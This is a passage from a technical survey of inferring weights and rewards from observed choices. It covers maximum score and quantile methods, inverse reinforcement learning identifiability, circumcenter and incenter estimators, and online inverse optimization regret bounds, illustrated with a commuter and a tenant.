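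The observer has only one sample, so Khan and colleagues create others by drawing m observations from it at random, with replacement. m has to grow with the sample size n but be small relative to it. Suppose the commuter took the ferry on 520 of 1,000 Thursdays. In about 90% of resamples of 1,000 Thursdays, the commuter takes the ferry at least half the time, so a threshold of 0.75 would keep all the ratios from 1 to 2. In resamples of 100, this happens only about 69% of the time, so the same threshold would keep only the ratio 1. But if the resamples are too small, their majorities for Monday and Tuesday are often wrong.

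Khan and colleagues test the method on simulated data with two groups of choosers, one of which is split evenly. The true identified set is a line segment in a plane. Maximum score never recovers this segment because its estimate always includes a two-dimensional region. The next table shows how often the quantile method recovers the segment exactly with a threshold of 0.75.

| Observations (n) | m about n^(1/4) | m about n^(1/2) | m about n^(3/4) |
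|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 9% | 19% |
| 100 | 32% | 72% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 99.5% | 84% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 96% |

These results are for an exactly even split. The simulations also cover nearly even splits. In one, with 10,000 observations, the true probability in the second group is about 50.4%, and the identified set is a two-dimensional region on one side of the segment. Maximum score finds that region in 66% of simulated samples. With resamples of 100, the quantile method returns the segment every time.

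This is a serious limitation. If the commuter took the ferry on 50.4% of Thursdays, the median assumption would allow any ratio between 1 and 2, but the quantile method would probably report exactly 1. Nearly even splits like this seem much more common in practice than exactly even ones, which require θ to lie on a particular line or plane, just as a tie between two corners of a linear menu did. Khan and colleagues argue that even splits are economically meaningful because they correspond to indifference, and that an evenly divided group of voters could decide a close election.

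### The 2019 UK election

Khan and colleagues apply both methods to the 650 constituencies in the 2019 UK general election, in which Labour won 202 seats. They study whether the party that won each seat in 2015 kept it, as happened in 561 seats. The features are whether the seat voted to leave the EU, whether the 2015 result was close, how fast incomes had grown, whether Labour won in 2015, and whether the seat both voted Leave and was won by Labour in 2015. These features divide the seats into 23 groups. The 2015 winners kept most of their seats in 17 groups, lost most in four, and kept half in two.

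Under maximum score, voting Leave lowered the retention index, the weighted sum of a seat's features, for Labour seats and either raised it or left it unchanged for other parties' seats. But maximum score doesn't determine whether Labour seats that voted Leave have a higher or lower index than other parties' seats that voted Remain. The quantile method gives these two kinds of seat the same index for thresholds between about 0.72 and 0.87. It also gives income growth a weight of zero. Above a threshold of about 0.90, the method rules out all weights.

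The extra precision is somewhat suspect. If a group splits evenly in the data by chance, resamples from that data will tend to split evenly too. The resamples are large fractions of the 650 seats, with 550 in the main results and 450 and 580 in the checks. The calculation also treats the seats as independent, although a national election affects them together. Khan and colleagues say that their probability estimates don't establish that Brexit caused Labour to lose the election.

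### Tests that are valid in small samples

Rosen and Ura take a more cautious approach. They test each candidate weight vector and keep those that the data don't reject. If a candidate is correct, the commuter takes the option it favours at least half the time. For example, a ratio of 3 favours the back road on Mondays. If the commuter takes the highway on 15 of 20 Mondays, the observer can reject this ratio at the 5% level, because even if both roads were equally likely, the commuter would take the highway that often only about 2% of the time.

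With several menus, the test finds the group of observations that most strongly contradicts the candidate. Searching for the worst group makes a large contradiction more likely by chance, so Rosen and Ura simulate the same search with fair coins to set the critical value. They prove that the test rejects a correct candidate no more often than its stated rate at any sample size, whether or not the weights are point identified. A smaller critical value would break this guarantee unless it also depended on the observed choices. They also give a lower bound on the probability of rejecting a wrong candidate, and this bound rises with the size of the contradiction.

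This approach avoids the jumps of maximum score. Suppose again that the commuter takes the ferry on 520 of 1,000 Thursdays. At a ratio of 1/2, the tunnel is the better choice, but a fair coin would produce at least 520 heads about 11% of the time, so the test doesn't reject that ratio at the 5% level. The test therefore keeps ratios on both sides of 1. However, an observer who is confident that u is continuous near zero loses information by using this test. If the true split is even, more data will never narrow the range to 1.

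### The price of a unique answer

Logit uses the even split without special treatment. The log-odds of an even split are zero, so the model requires θ·d₃ = 0. If the ferry share in a sample is 52% instead of 50%, the estimated ratio moves only slightly above 1, and the error shrinks as the sample grows. Probit, which assumes that u is normally distributed, works similarly.

But both models rely on the size of each majority, which the median model ignores because the spread of u can vary. Suppose the true weights are (1, 1), but traffic reports make unobserved influences three times as large on Mondays as logit assumes. The commuter then takes the highway on only 58% of Mondays instead of 73%. If the river road still gets 88% of Tuesdays, the logit equations are

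2θ₁ − θ₂ = 1/3

−θ₁ + 3θ₂ = 2

and the solution is about (0.60, 0.87), a ratio of 1.44. An app that used these weights would recommend a route that is 6 points worse on speed and 5 points better on savings, although the commuter's true weights favour the alternative.

In Komarova's simulation with 5,000 observations, the spread of u also varies with the features. Logit puts the two unknown weights at 1.48 and −0.54, and probit at 1.51 and −0.55, compared with true values of 1.25 and −0.5. All of these estimates lie inside the median model's bounds, so the bounds alone would not have revealed the error. The logit confidence intervals do contain the true values, but they are wider than the bounds. (The comparison flatters the bounds somewhat, since they treat the majorities in the sample as the true ones.)

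More menus can reveal that logit's assumption is wrong. With only Mondays and Tuesdays, the commuter's two weights fit the two choice rates perfectly, so the observer can't detect the error. But those weights, (0.60, 0.87), also predict that the commuter will take the ferry on about 57% of Thursdays. If the commuter takes it on only half of them, the logit model can't fit all three menus, while the median model still can.

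## Rewards behind optimal behaviour over time

In the examples so far, one choice did not affect the options available for the next. But taking a job or moving to another town changes the options a person will have later. An observer then has to work out whether the person liked the choice itself or what it led to.

At each step of a Markov decision process, an agent takes an action and receives a reward. The current state and the action determine the probabilities of the next state. A reward t steps in the future counts γᵗ times as much as one now, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. A policy assigns an action to each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total of discounted rewards from every state. In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer knows all of this except the rewards.

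Suppose a tenant lives in flat A or flat B, and each month asks the landlord for the flat they want next month. The landlord always agrees. The tenant always asks for B, so if they start in A, they move to B and stay there. Let γ be 0.9.

### Inequalities for the reward

Suppose first that the reward depends only on the state, and write the rewards of all the states as a list R. Let P₁ be the matrix of transition probabilities under the observed policy. The value of a state is its own reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, so the list of values V satisfies V = R + γP₁V. Solving this gives V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix.

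Now let Pₐ be the transition matrix for another action a. The observed action is at least as good as a in every state if P₁V ≥ PₐV, or

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Ng and Russell showed in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* that a policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, the agent can't increase its expected discounted reward by taking a different action once and then returning to the policy. Checking single deviations is enough because if one deviation never helps, adding another doesn't either, and discounting makes the distant future negligible. With 100 states and 4 actions, the observer checks 300 inequalities, one for each alternative action in each state, instead of comparing 4¹⁰⁰ policies.

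The inequalities are linear in R, so the rewards that fit form a cone, like the commuter's weights, and the zero reward always fits.

For the tenant, every inequality reduces to V(B) ≥ V(A). Living in B forever is worth 10R(B), and starting in A and moving to B is worth R(A) + 9R(B), so the condition is R(B) ≥ R(A). Rewards of 0 for A and 1 for B satisfy it, as do 0 and 100, or 50 and 51. Multiplying both rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to both doesn't change whether the condition holds.

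Ng and Russell use a linear program to pick one reward function. For each state, the program takes the expected value of the next state under the observed action and subtracts the highest expected value under any other action. It maximizes the sum of these differences. The rewards must satisfy the inequalities and stay within a fixed limit, which sets their scale. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, the program also subtracts a penalty proportional to the total absolute size of the rewards, which favours rewards that are zero in most states.

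If the tenant's rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the program maximizes

2(R(B) − R(A)) − λ(|R(A)| + |R(B)|).

The solution is −1 for A and 1 for B when λ is below 2, and zero for both when λ is above 2. Too large a penalty therefore brings back the zero reward, which is consistent with any behaviour.

With only two flats, all rewards with R(B) > R(A) agree up to scale and a constant, so it hardly matters which reward the observer picks. It matters more if the tenant could also live in a third flat, C. If the tenant always asks for B, the observer learns that B is at least as good as A and C. If a fire then closes B, the observer can't tell whether the tenant would prefer A or C.

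### Potential shaping

Many more rewards fit the observed behaviour if rewards can also depend on the action and the next state. Suppose the tenant gets 1 for each month in B and loses 1 for the paperwork each time they request a move. The next table compares this reward with a very different one.

| Situation | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| in A, asks to stay | 0 | 0 |
| in A, asks for B | −1 | 8 |
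| in B, asks to stay | 1 | 0 |
| in B, asks for A | 0 | −10 |

Under the second reward, the tenant gets nothing from living in B but enjoys moving there and hates leaving. Yet both rewards give a total of 8 for moving from A to B and staying there, and 0 for staying in A. For a tenant who starts in B, every total is 10 lower under the second reward, so the best policy is again the same.

The second reward comes from the first by potential shaping. The observer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for going from s to s′. Here Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10. Over a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the additions come to

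[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The second term subtracts the γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket. The same cancellation happens at every later step, so after n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left. As n grows, γⁿΦ(sₙ) goes to zero, because Φ is bounded on a finite set of states. Every total from s₀ therefore changes by −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does, so the optimal policies stay the same.

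Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, also proved a converse, that any change to the reward apart from potential shaping and multiplication by a positive number can make a suboptimal policy look optimal in some environment. Adding a constant c to every reward counts as potential shaping, with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state.

### What each kind of data leaves ambiguous

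If the observer only needs the optimal policy to stay the same in one known environment, the reward can change in many more ways. Skalse and colleagues describe all of them. A function Ψ can assign any value to each state s, as long as the rewards meet two conditions. For each optimal action, the expected reward plus γ times the expected Ψ of the next state must equal Ψ(s). For every other action, that sum must be less than Ψ(s), by any positive amount. Ψ is then the new value function, and the optimal actions are the same as before.

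This result assumes that the observed policy takes every optimal action with positive probability. Under this assumption, if the tenant never asks for A, then R(B) > R(A). The zero reward is also ruled out, because under it the tenant would sometimes ask for each flat. But the assumption is doubtful for real people. A tenant who likes both flats equally but always asks for B out of habit would seem to prefer B.

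Noisy behaviour reveals more, as it did for the commuter. Skalse and colleagues study agents who choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the expected total reward after that action and the observer knows β. They also study agents who maximize reward plus a bonus for randomness. In both cases, the remaining ambiguity consists of potential shaping and redistribution. Redistribution changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes without changing their average. For example, if an application succeeds half the time, rewards of 10 for success and 0 for failure are equivalent to 5 for each.

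| Unlimited data | Changes to the reward that the data can't reveal |
|---|---|
| optimal policy, with every optimal action shown | any change that keeps the same optimal actions |
| noisily rational policy | potential shaping, redistribution |
| noisy comparisons of short stretches of behaviour | changes to rewards for impossible transitions |
| noisy comparisons of whole courses of behaviour | potential shaping with equal potential in all starting states, changes to rewards for unreachable transitions |
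| choices between gambles over whole courses of behaviour | the same, and positive scaling |

Comparisons of short stretches reveal the most because they can include a comparison of one step with no steps. If someone compares a single month in B with no months anywhere, the log-odds of their answer give the reward for that month directly. People may not be able to answer such a question sensibly.

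In some environments, noiseless comparisons of short stretches of behaviour reveal only the order of the rewards and which of them are zero. That may not be enough to find the best policy when outcomes are random. For example, a sure reward of 1 is better than an even chance of 1.5 or nothing but worse than an even chance of 3 or nothing, although 1.5 and 3 both rank above 1. Each type of data in the table is enough to find an optimal policy, as long as the environment stays the same.

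### When the environment changes

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that someone who only wants to imitate behaviour doesn't need the agent's true reward. Ambiguity about the reward matters when someone uses the inferred reward in a new environment.

The two rewards in the tenant's table led to the same behaviour while the landlord agreed to every request. Suppose flat B now has a permanent occupant, so the landlord refuses every request to move there. Under the first reward, asking for B reduces the total reward by 1 and achieves nothing, so the tenant should stop. Under the second, each request from A still adds 8, so an observer who uses it would advise the tenant to ask every month forever.

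The second reward fails here because the table assigns it to the request, whatever the landlord's answer. If it also depended on the next state, a refused request would earn −1, as it does under the first reward, and potential shaping would still leave the optimal behaviour unchanged. But with a reward of this kind, the observer could have assigned a refusal any value, even −1,000 or 1,000, while the landlord always agreed, because no refusal occurred.

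Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If an action's transition probabilities differ between the old and new environments, then for any expected reward we choose, some reward function that is equivalent to the true one in the old environment gives the action that expected reward in the new one. This holds for all the policy data in the table, even if the probabilities change only slightly. The theorem shows that the data can't rule out a badly wrong learned reward, not that the learned reward will be badly wrong in practice.

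Ambiguity about the reward can do harm even in the old environment if the agent doesn't discount future rewards exponentially (by γᵗ). *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) considers someone who weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + t), which matches human behaviour better than γᵗ does. Buying a gym membership gives them a reward of −1, exercising at the next step gives −16, and the benefits one step later give 30. Before buying, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so they join. After joining, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they don't exercise. The paper proves that if an agent discounts in any way other than exponentially, its behaviour generally reveals too little about its reward to identify the correct optimal policy, even if the observer knows how it discounts.

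### Several environments or discount factors

A second agent with the same reward but a different discount factor can help an observer separate immediate rewards from future ones. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) study this in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* for agents who maximize reward plus a bonus for randomness. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards, but one policy provides only n(k − 1) independent probabilities. The n missing numbers are the values of the states, which the observer can choose freely. Each choice gives exactly one reward that fits the policy.

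Suppose a noisy tenant with discount factor γ = 0.9 asks for B in 71% of months (log-odds of 0.9), whichever flat they are in. One explanation is that a month in B is worth 1 more than a month in A. Another is that the tenant doesn't care where they live but gets a reward of 0.9 for asking for B. Observing a second tenant with the same reward but a discount factor of 0.5 would distinguish these explanations. Under the first, the log-odds would be 0.5, so this tenant would ask for B in 62% of months. Under the second, they would still ask for B in 71% of months, because the reward for asking is immediate and so isn't discounted.

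Cao and colleagues prove that the behaviour of two such agents identifies the reward up to a constant if their discount factors or environments differ enough. They also note that many popular methods tacitly assume an agent who ignores the future. For our tenant, that means adopting the second explanation without checking it. A single agent with a deadline may also be enough. In the last month of the lease, a tenant who cares only about where they live has no reason to prefer either request, while one who enjoys asking for B still asks for it 71% of the time.

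These results depend on noise. Two perfectly optimal tenants would both ask for B every month under either explanation, so observing the second would add no information. Cao and colleagues cite work by Amin, Singh and others, who showed that observing an optimal agent in several well-chosen environments can identify a reward that depends only on the state, up to scale and a constant.

In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) put the condition for noisy agents in a form that an observer can check. For two agents, a matrix built from their transition probabilities and discount factors must have rank 2n − 1. The rank does not measure how easily the observer can tell two explanations apart. If the second tenant's discount factor were 0.89, the first explanation would imply that they ask for B in 70.9%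 of months instead of 71.1%, and the observer would need an enormous number of months to detect the difference.

Observing more agents doesn't always narrow down the reward. Suppose the tenant enjoys summer more than winter, whichever flat they live in. No action affects the season, so no number of agents can reveal this part of the reward. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any variable, such as the weather or the stock market, that evolves independently of the agent's actions and the other variables. They also give conditions under which any reward that fits two agents produces an optimal policy in a third environment, even though the reward itself remains ambiguous.

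### The feasible reward set

Instead of trying to find one reward, an observer can estimate the set of all rewards that make the observed policy optimal, known as the feasible set. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this set for problems with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. Every feasible reward has the form

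r(s, a) = V(s) − E[V(s′)] − A(s, a),

where V can be any function of the state and the step. A(s, a) is zero for actions the agent takes and can be any non-negative number for the others. Only whether the agent ever takes an action matters, not how often, because an optimal agent takes only optimal actions. Metelli and colleagues also require all rewards to lie between −1 and 1.

They prove that small errors in the estimated transition probabilities lead to small errors in the feasible set. This stops being true if rewards can depend only on the state, so an assumption that shrinks the set can also make it more sensitive to estimation errors. Suppose an agent chooses an action that leads to a garden 51% of the time and a car park otherwise, over one that leads to each half the time. The garden's reward must then be at least as high as the car park's. An observer who misestimates the 51% as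 49% will conclude that the car park's reward must be at least as high as the garden's. Rewards of 1 for the garden and −1 for the car park are in the true set, but nothing in the estimated set is close to them. If rewards can also depend on the action, adding a bonus of 0.02 for the chosen action makes these rewards fit the estimate.

Metelli and colleagues also prove that estimating the set to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, takes on the order of

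H³SA(log(1/δ) + S)/ε²

queries, where H is the number of steps, S the number of states and A the number of actions. Doubling the number of steps multiplies the requirement by eight. Sampling all states and actions equally comes close to this minimum.

Their observer can ask what the agent would do in any state, but recorded behaviour covers only the states the agent visited. If we only see the tenant living in B, we don't know what they would do in A. A reward that is certain to be feasible must then make both requests from A optimal. If rewards depend only on the flat, this forces R(A) = R(B), which is useless because it doesn't distinguish the flats. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) therefore concludes that the original feasible set is not a good target when the observer has only recorded behaviour.

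*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) shows that also observing less competent agents can shrink the feasible set significantly, and *Reward Compatibility* (2025) defines the set for an agent whose loss lies in a known range. Suppose a second tenant has the same reward but always asks for A, and we know that they lose at most 3 units of reward in total by doing so. Their loss is 9(R(B) − R(A)), so R(B) can exceed R(A) by at most 1/3. This also limits the scale of the reward, but only because we already knew the loss in units of reward.

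### Good predictions from an unidentified objective

An observer may be able to predict behaviour in new states without identifying the objective. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* proves this for a controller that plans several steps ahead, takes the first action, and plans again. With quadratic penalties and linear dynamics, each action is a linear function of the state plus a constant.

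With one state variable and one control, the graph of this function is a straight line. Two observations in different states determine the line, and further observations add nothing. If the objective has three unknown parameters, the observer cannot identify all three from the line's slope and intercept. Yet every objective that fits the two observations predicts the right action in every state. With more state variables, the predictions are exact on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface through the observed states, and the error grows at most in proportion to the distance from that surface.

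These guarantees assume that the controller always plans the same number of steps ahead. The paper tests changes to this number in a simulated system with two state variables and one control. The observer infers three unknown penalties from eight actions by a controller that plans 10 steps ahead. The policy has only two coefficients, so the penalties aren't identifiable. The next table shows the average error in predicting actions in new states when the controller plans only 4 or 2 steps ahead.

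| Method | 4 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps, noisy data | 2 steps, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| infer the objective, allowing for replanning | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| infer the objective, assuming one fixed plan | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| copy the observed policy | 0.70 | 1.86 | 0.68 | 1.84 |

Even the wrong objective predicted much better than a copy of the policy did, because the observer could use it to recompute the best actions for the shorter plan. Allowing for replanning halved the error when the data were exact, but made little difference when they were noisy.

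## Explicit rules for picking one consistent parameter

On Thursday, a navigation app has to recommend either the tunnel or the ferry. The commuter's choices on the first two mornings are consistent with any ratio θ₂/θ₁ from 1/3 to 2. The middle of the range is a possible compromise, but it depends on the normalization, as the next table shows. The last column gives the probability that the ferry is the better route if every value in the range is equally likely.

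| Normalization | Consistent range | Ratio θ₂/θ₁ at the midpoint | Probability that the ferry is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁ = 1 | θ₂ from 1/3 to 2 | 7/6, or 1.17 | 60% |
| θ₂ = 1 | θ₁ from 1/2 to 3 | 4/7, or 0.57 | 20% |
| weights sum to 1 | θ₁ from 1/3 to 3/4 | 11/13, or 0.85 | 40% |
| unit length | angle from 18.4° to 63.4° | 0.87 | 41% |

The ferry is better when the ratio is above 1, so the first midpoint favours the ferry and the other three favour the tunnel.

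A uniform prior is no more neutral than a midpoint, because a prior that is uniform in θ₂/θ₁ is not uniform in θ₁/θ₂. An app that maximizes expected utility acts on the prior's average weights. In this example, those weights point in the same direction as the midpoint, so the app makes the same recommendations as it would using the midpoint.

Repeating the same menus doesn't correct a bad prior either. Apart from ties, every consistent vector predicts the observed choices with certainty, so Bayes' rule removes the inconsistent vectors and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. But with logit choices, the data would eventually outweigh the prior.

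### Staying close to a reference vector

Sometimes the observer already has rough estimates of the weights, such as those from another city. Ahuja and Orlin's rule is to change these estimates as little as possible while making the observed choice optimal.

Suppose the reference vector is (1, 3), which fails on Monday because it favours the back road. The smallest total change raises the speed weight by 0.5 and gives (1.5, 3). Minimizing the larger of the two changes gives (4/3, 8/3), and minimizing straight-line distance gives (1.4, 2.8). All three have a ratio of 2, which is the edge of the cone, because the shortest path into a set from outside ends at its boundary.

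An estimate on the boundary barely explains the data. With a ratio of 2, the highway and the back road tie on Monday, so an app using these weights could recommend either. The rule leaves a reference vector inside the cone, such as (1, 1), unchanged. If the reference vector is (−1, −1), the nearest vector in the cone is zero, so the observer also needs a normalization. Most of the answer comes from the reference vector, so the rule is sensible when that vector contains real information, but not when the observer made it up.

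### The circumcenter and worst-case regret

Besbes and colleagues choose the vector that limits regret if it is wrong. Their rule uses the angle between the app's weights θ̂ and the true weights θ. As before, they scale θ to length one. They also assume that the features of any two options on a menu differ by a vector no longer than one, since larger differences could make regret arbitrarily large.

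Let d be the features of the commuter's best option minus those of the app's choice. The app's choice scores at least as high as the commuter's best option under the app's weights θ̂, so θ̂·d ≤ 0 and the angle between θ̂ and d is at least 90°. If the angle between θ̂ and the commuter's weights θ is φ, then the angle between θ and d is at least 90° − φ. The regret θ·d is therefore at most cos(90° − φ) = sin φ. If φ is 90° or more, regret can reach its maximum of 1.

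θ is unknown, but the app can choose the θ̂ that makes the largest possible φ as small as possible. This θ̂ is the circumcenter of the consistent set, and its largest possible φ is the uncertainty angle. The circumcenter is the axis of the narrowest circular cone that contains the set.

The commuter's cone is 45 degrees wide, so its uncertainty angle is 22.5 degrees. Its circumcenter is the direction halfway between the edges, which has a ratio of 0.867 and a worst-case regret of sin 22.5°, or 0.383. The other midpoints in the table have worst-case regrets of 0.51, 0.55 and 0.39, and either edge of the cone has 0.71.

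No other deterministic rule can guarantee a loss below 0.383 here. The menu could contain two options whose difference has length one and is perpendicular to the circumcenter. The first option is better by 0.383 if the true weights lie on one edge of the cone, and the second is better by the same amount if they lie on the other edge, so the app could lose 0.383 whichever option it recommends.

Besbes and colleagues prove the upper bound for every consistent set. For each uncertainty angle, they prove a matching lower bound for at least one set, meaning that no rule can do better on that set. A better rule may exist for other sets with the same angle.

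The guarantee covers the worst menu the app could face. In the commuter example, the circumcenter also minimizes the worst-case regret on every menu of two options, because it points in the direction of the sum of the two edges, each scaled to unit length. On the menu with difference (−4, 5), for instance, using the circumcenter leads to the bus, which has a worst-case regret of 2.21, compared with 2.68 for the taxi.

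### The incenter

Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues propose the vector in the consistent set that is furthest, by angle, from the set's boundary. They call this vector the incenter, and it is the axis of the widest circular cone that fits inside the set.

Each boundary comes from a condition θ·d ≥ 0, where d is again an observed feature difference. If θ has length one, then θ·d divided by the length of d is the sine of the angle between θ and that boundary. The incenter therefore makes r as large as possible subject to

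θ·d ≥ r‖d‖ for every observed d, and ‖θ‖ = 1.

The unit-length condition makes this problem non-convex, but if the best r is positive, we can divide θ by r. The conditions become θ·d ≥ ‖d‖, and the new vector has length 1/r, so maximizing r is the same as minimizing the length. The problem is now

minimize ‖θ‖ subject to θ·d ≥ ‖d‖ for every observed d.

This is a convex program, and a computer can solve it efficiently if the menus are short enough to list. Scaling the solution to length one gives the incenter. The method works only if the cone has an interior, because otherwise r would be zero.

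For the commuter, the conditions are

2θ₁ − θ₂ ≥ √5

−θ₁ + 3θ₂ ≥ √10.

The shortest solution is about (1.97, 1.71), where both conditions hold with equality. Its ratio is 0.867, the same as the circumcenter's. With two weights, the two centers always coincide, because the direction halfway between the edges is both the furthest from the boundary and the one that minimizes the largest distance to any consistent vector.

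Unlike the circumcenter, the incenter is justified by its protection against errors in the recorded features. On Monday, the difference d₁ has length 2.24, and the incenter would still explain the choice if an error moved d₁ by up to 0.383 times this length, or 0.86 points, in any direction. A vector on the boundary of the consistent set can fail to explain the choice after even a tiny error.

The convex program can also keep the estimate near a reference vector. Instead of minimizing the length of θ, the observer minimizes its distance from the reference, with the same conditions on the margins. The estimate no longer ends up on the edge of the cone. From the reference (1, 3), the result is about (2.29, 2.35), a ratio of 1.03. From (10, 30), which represents the same preferences, it is about (14.9, 27.6), a ratio of 1.85. The length of the reference vector now matters, and a longer one has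 more influence. (For choices that no single vector explains, the paper turns the conditions into penalties, which gives its augmented suboptimality loss.)

Both centers also depend on the units of the features, as unit-length scaling does. If the observer records speed in tenths of a point, the ratio for the direction halfway between the cone's edges falls from 0.867 to 0.58, measured in the old units. An app using the new ratio would recommend the taxi instead of the bus. The minimax guarantee still holds, but for menus whose size is measured in the new units. Calling either center the best choice therefore assumes that the units are meaningful.

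### Where the two centers differ

With three weights, the centers can be far apart. One example is the narrow cone of vectors (100, a, b), where (a, b) lies in the triangle with corners (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 3) and sides of length 3, 4 and 5. Because the cone is narrow, distances within the triangle are almost proportional to angles between the vectors.

The smallest circle that encloses the triangle has radius 2.5 and center (2, 1.5), the midpoint of the longest side. The largest circle inside the triangle has radius 1 and center (1, 1). The circumcenter is therefore about (100, 2, 1.5), almost on the boundary, and the incenter is about (100, 1, 1).

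The furthest corner is 3.16 from the incenter and 2.5 from the circumcenter, so using the incenter raises the bound on regret from about 0.025 to 0.032, but it gives every observed choice a clear margin. At the circumcenter, the choice that produced the longest side is nearly a tie.

The circumcenter is also much harder to compute. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues prove that even finding the largest angle between a given vector and a cone is NP-hard if the cone is described by inequalities. The most distant vector lies on one of the cone's edges, and there can be far more edges than inequalities. A cone whose cross-section is a 50-dimensional cube, for instance, has 100 faces but about 10¹⁵ edges. Finding the incenter requires only the distance to each face.

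They compared the rules on simulated data. A chooser had to find the lowest-cost combination of six yes-or-no items that met four constraints. (The costs are utilities with the sign flipped.) They drew ten vectors of true costs at random and, from each, generated 100 choices for training and 100 for testing. The choices contained no errors, so the true costs were always in the consistent set.

The experiments compared seven methods, including ellipsoidal versions of both centers, which use cones with an elliptical cross-section. The incenter and the two ellipsoidal methods performed about equally well and clearly beat the others, including the ordinary circumcenter, at recovering the true costs, predicting new decisions and finding low-cost combinations. Producing the results took 69 seconds when picking an arbitrary consistent vector, 98 with the incenter, 915 with the ellipsoidal incenter,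 1,323 with the circumcenter and 1,345 with the ellipsoidal circumcenter.

The paper suggests that the three leading methods did well because they choose vectors away from the boundary. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate this cause. The experiment also measures average performance on random menus, whereas the circumcenter minimizes the loss on the worst menu. With only six costs, the computer could still list all the cone's edges, so the difference in running time would probably be larger in bigger problems.

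### Recommending a route every morning

So far the app has had a fixed set of observations and made one decision. In online inverse linear optimization, it recommends an option each round, then sees what the chooser would have picked and can update its weights. The goal is to keep total regret over T rounds low, whatever menus it is given.

Besbes and colleagues prove that recomputing the circumcenter each morning, though it seems a natural approach, can make total regret grow in proportion to T for some consistent sets. The app can keep making serious mistakes while learning almost nothing from them.

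For example, in the triangle, suppose the true weights are (100, 0, 0) and the app uses the circumcenter, (100, 2, 1.5). The first menu has two options. Subtracting the second option's features from the first's gives ((12 − ε)/100, −3, −4), where ε is tiny. The first option scores ε lower under the app's weights, so the app recommends the second. Under the true weights, the first option scores 12 − ε higher. With the true weights and the feature difference each scaled to length one, the regret is about 0.024.

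The commuter takes the first option, which shows that 3a + 4b is at most 12 − ε. This removes only a thin strip along the longest side. What remains is a slightly smaller triangle of the same shape, with its circumcenter again in the middle of the longest side, so a similar menu can cause the same mistake the next morning. If the strips are thin enough, the triangle keeps at least half its original size for all T mornings, and the app loses at least 0.012 every time. (The circumcenter of the cone is not exactly that of the flat triangle, but making the right angle slightly wider solves this.)

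Whenever the app and the commuter choose differently, the new condition θ·d ≥ 0 excludes the app's weights or puts them on the boundary. If those weights were well inside the set, the condition would also exclude a large part of the set, so the app would learn more from a serious mistake.

Besbes and colleagues therefore enclose the consistent set in an ellipsoidal cone and use the cone's axis. The axis is always well inside the cone, though it may lie outside the consistent set. When the app makes a serious mistake, the new condition cuts the cone through its axis, and the method fits a new ellipsoidal cone around the half that remains. With n weights, each such cut reduces the product of the cone's squared widths by a factor of at least e^(1/(n−1)).

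Repeated cuts can make the cone long and thin, and its longest width can even grow. The method avoids this by skipping the update when the morning's regret is provably at most n/T, so these mornings together add at most n to the total regret. If the consistent set is initially too wide to fit in such a cone, the method starts with only the directions it has observed and adds others as they appear.

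The resulting total regret is at most of order n⁴ ln T. In simulated shopping decisions with up to 25 unknown weights and 5,000 rounds, the method had lower regret than two earlier online algorithms.

### How total regret grows

Bärmann, Pokutta and Schneider introduced the online problem in 2017 and achieved total regret of order √T, as Sakaue, Bao and Tsuchiya (2025) recount in *Revisiting Online Learning Approach to Inverse Linear Optimization*. A simple method with this bound starts from zero weights and adds ηd after each morning, where d is the features of the commuter's choice minus those of the recommendation and η is a step size. The squared distance from the true weights becomes

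‖θ̂ + ηd − θ‖² = ‖θ̂ − θ‖² − 2η(θ − θ̂)·d + η²‖d‖².

Since θ̂·d ≤ 0, the product (θ − θ̂)·d is at least the morning's regret, θ·d. A costly mistake therefore brings the estimate closer to the truth, apart from the small last term. If θ has length one and no d is longer than one, adding up T mornings gives

2η × (total regret) ≤ 1 + η²T.

With η = 1/√T, the total regret is at most √T. The app doesn't need T in advance. Its weights are always η times the sum of past differences, so changing η only rescales them and every recommendation stays the same.

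Scale invariance also explains why regret uses the true weights. If regret measured how far the commuter's choice falls short under the app's own weights, the app could make this shortfall as small as it liked by shrinking those weights, as *Simple Projection-Free Algorithm for Contextual Recommendation with Logarithmic Regret and Robustness* (2026) points out.

The next table shows how the regret bounds have improved. The bounds leave out constant factors, so they show how regret grows but not which method does best on a small problem.

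| Method | Year | Bound on total regret | Does the work per round grow with time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| gradient descent | 2017 | √T | no |
| ellipsoidal cones | 2021 | n⁴ ln T | yes |
| centroid of the possible weights | 2021 | n ln T | yes |
| online Newton step | 2025 | n ln T | no |
| variable metric | 2026 | n | no |
| revocable variable metric | 2026 | √n | yes |

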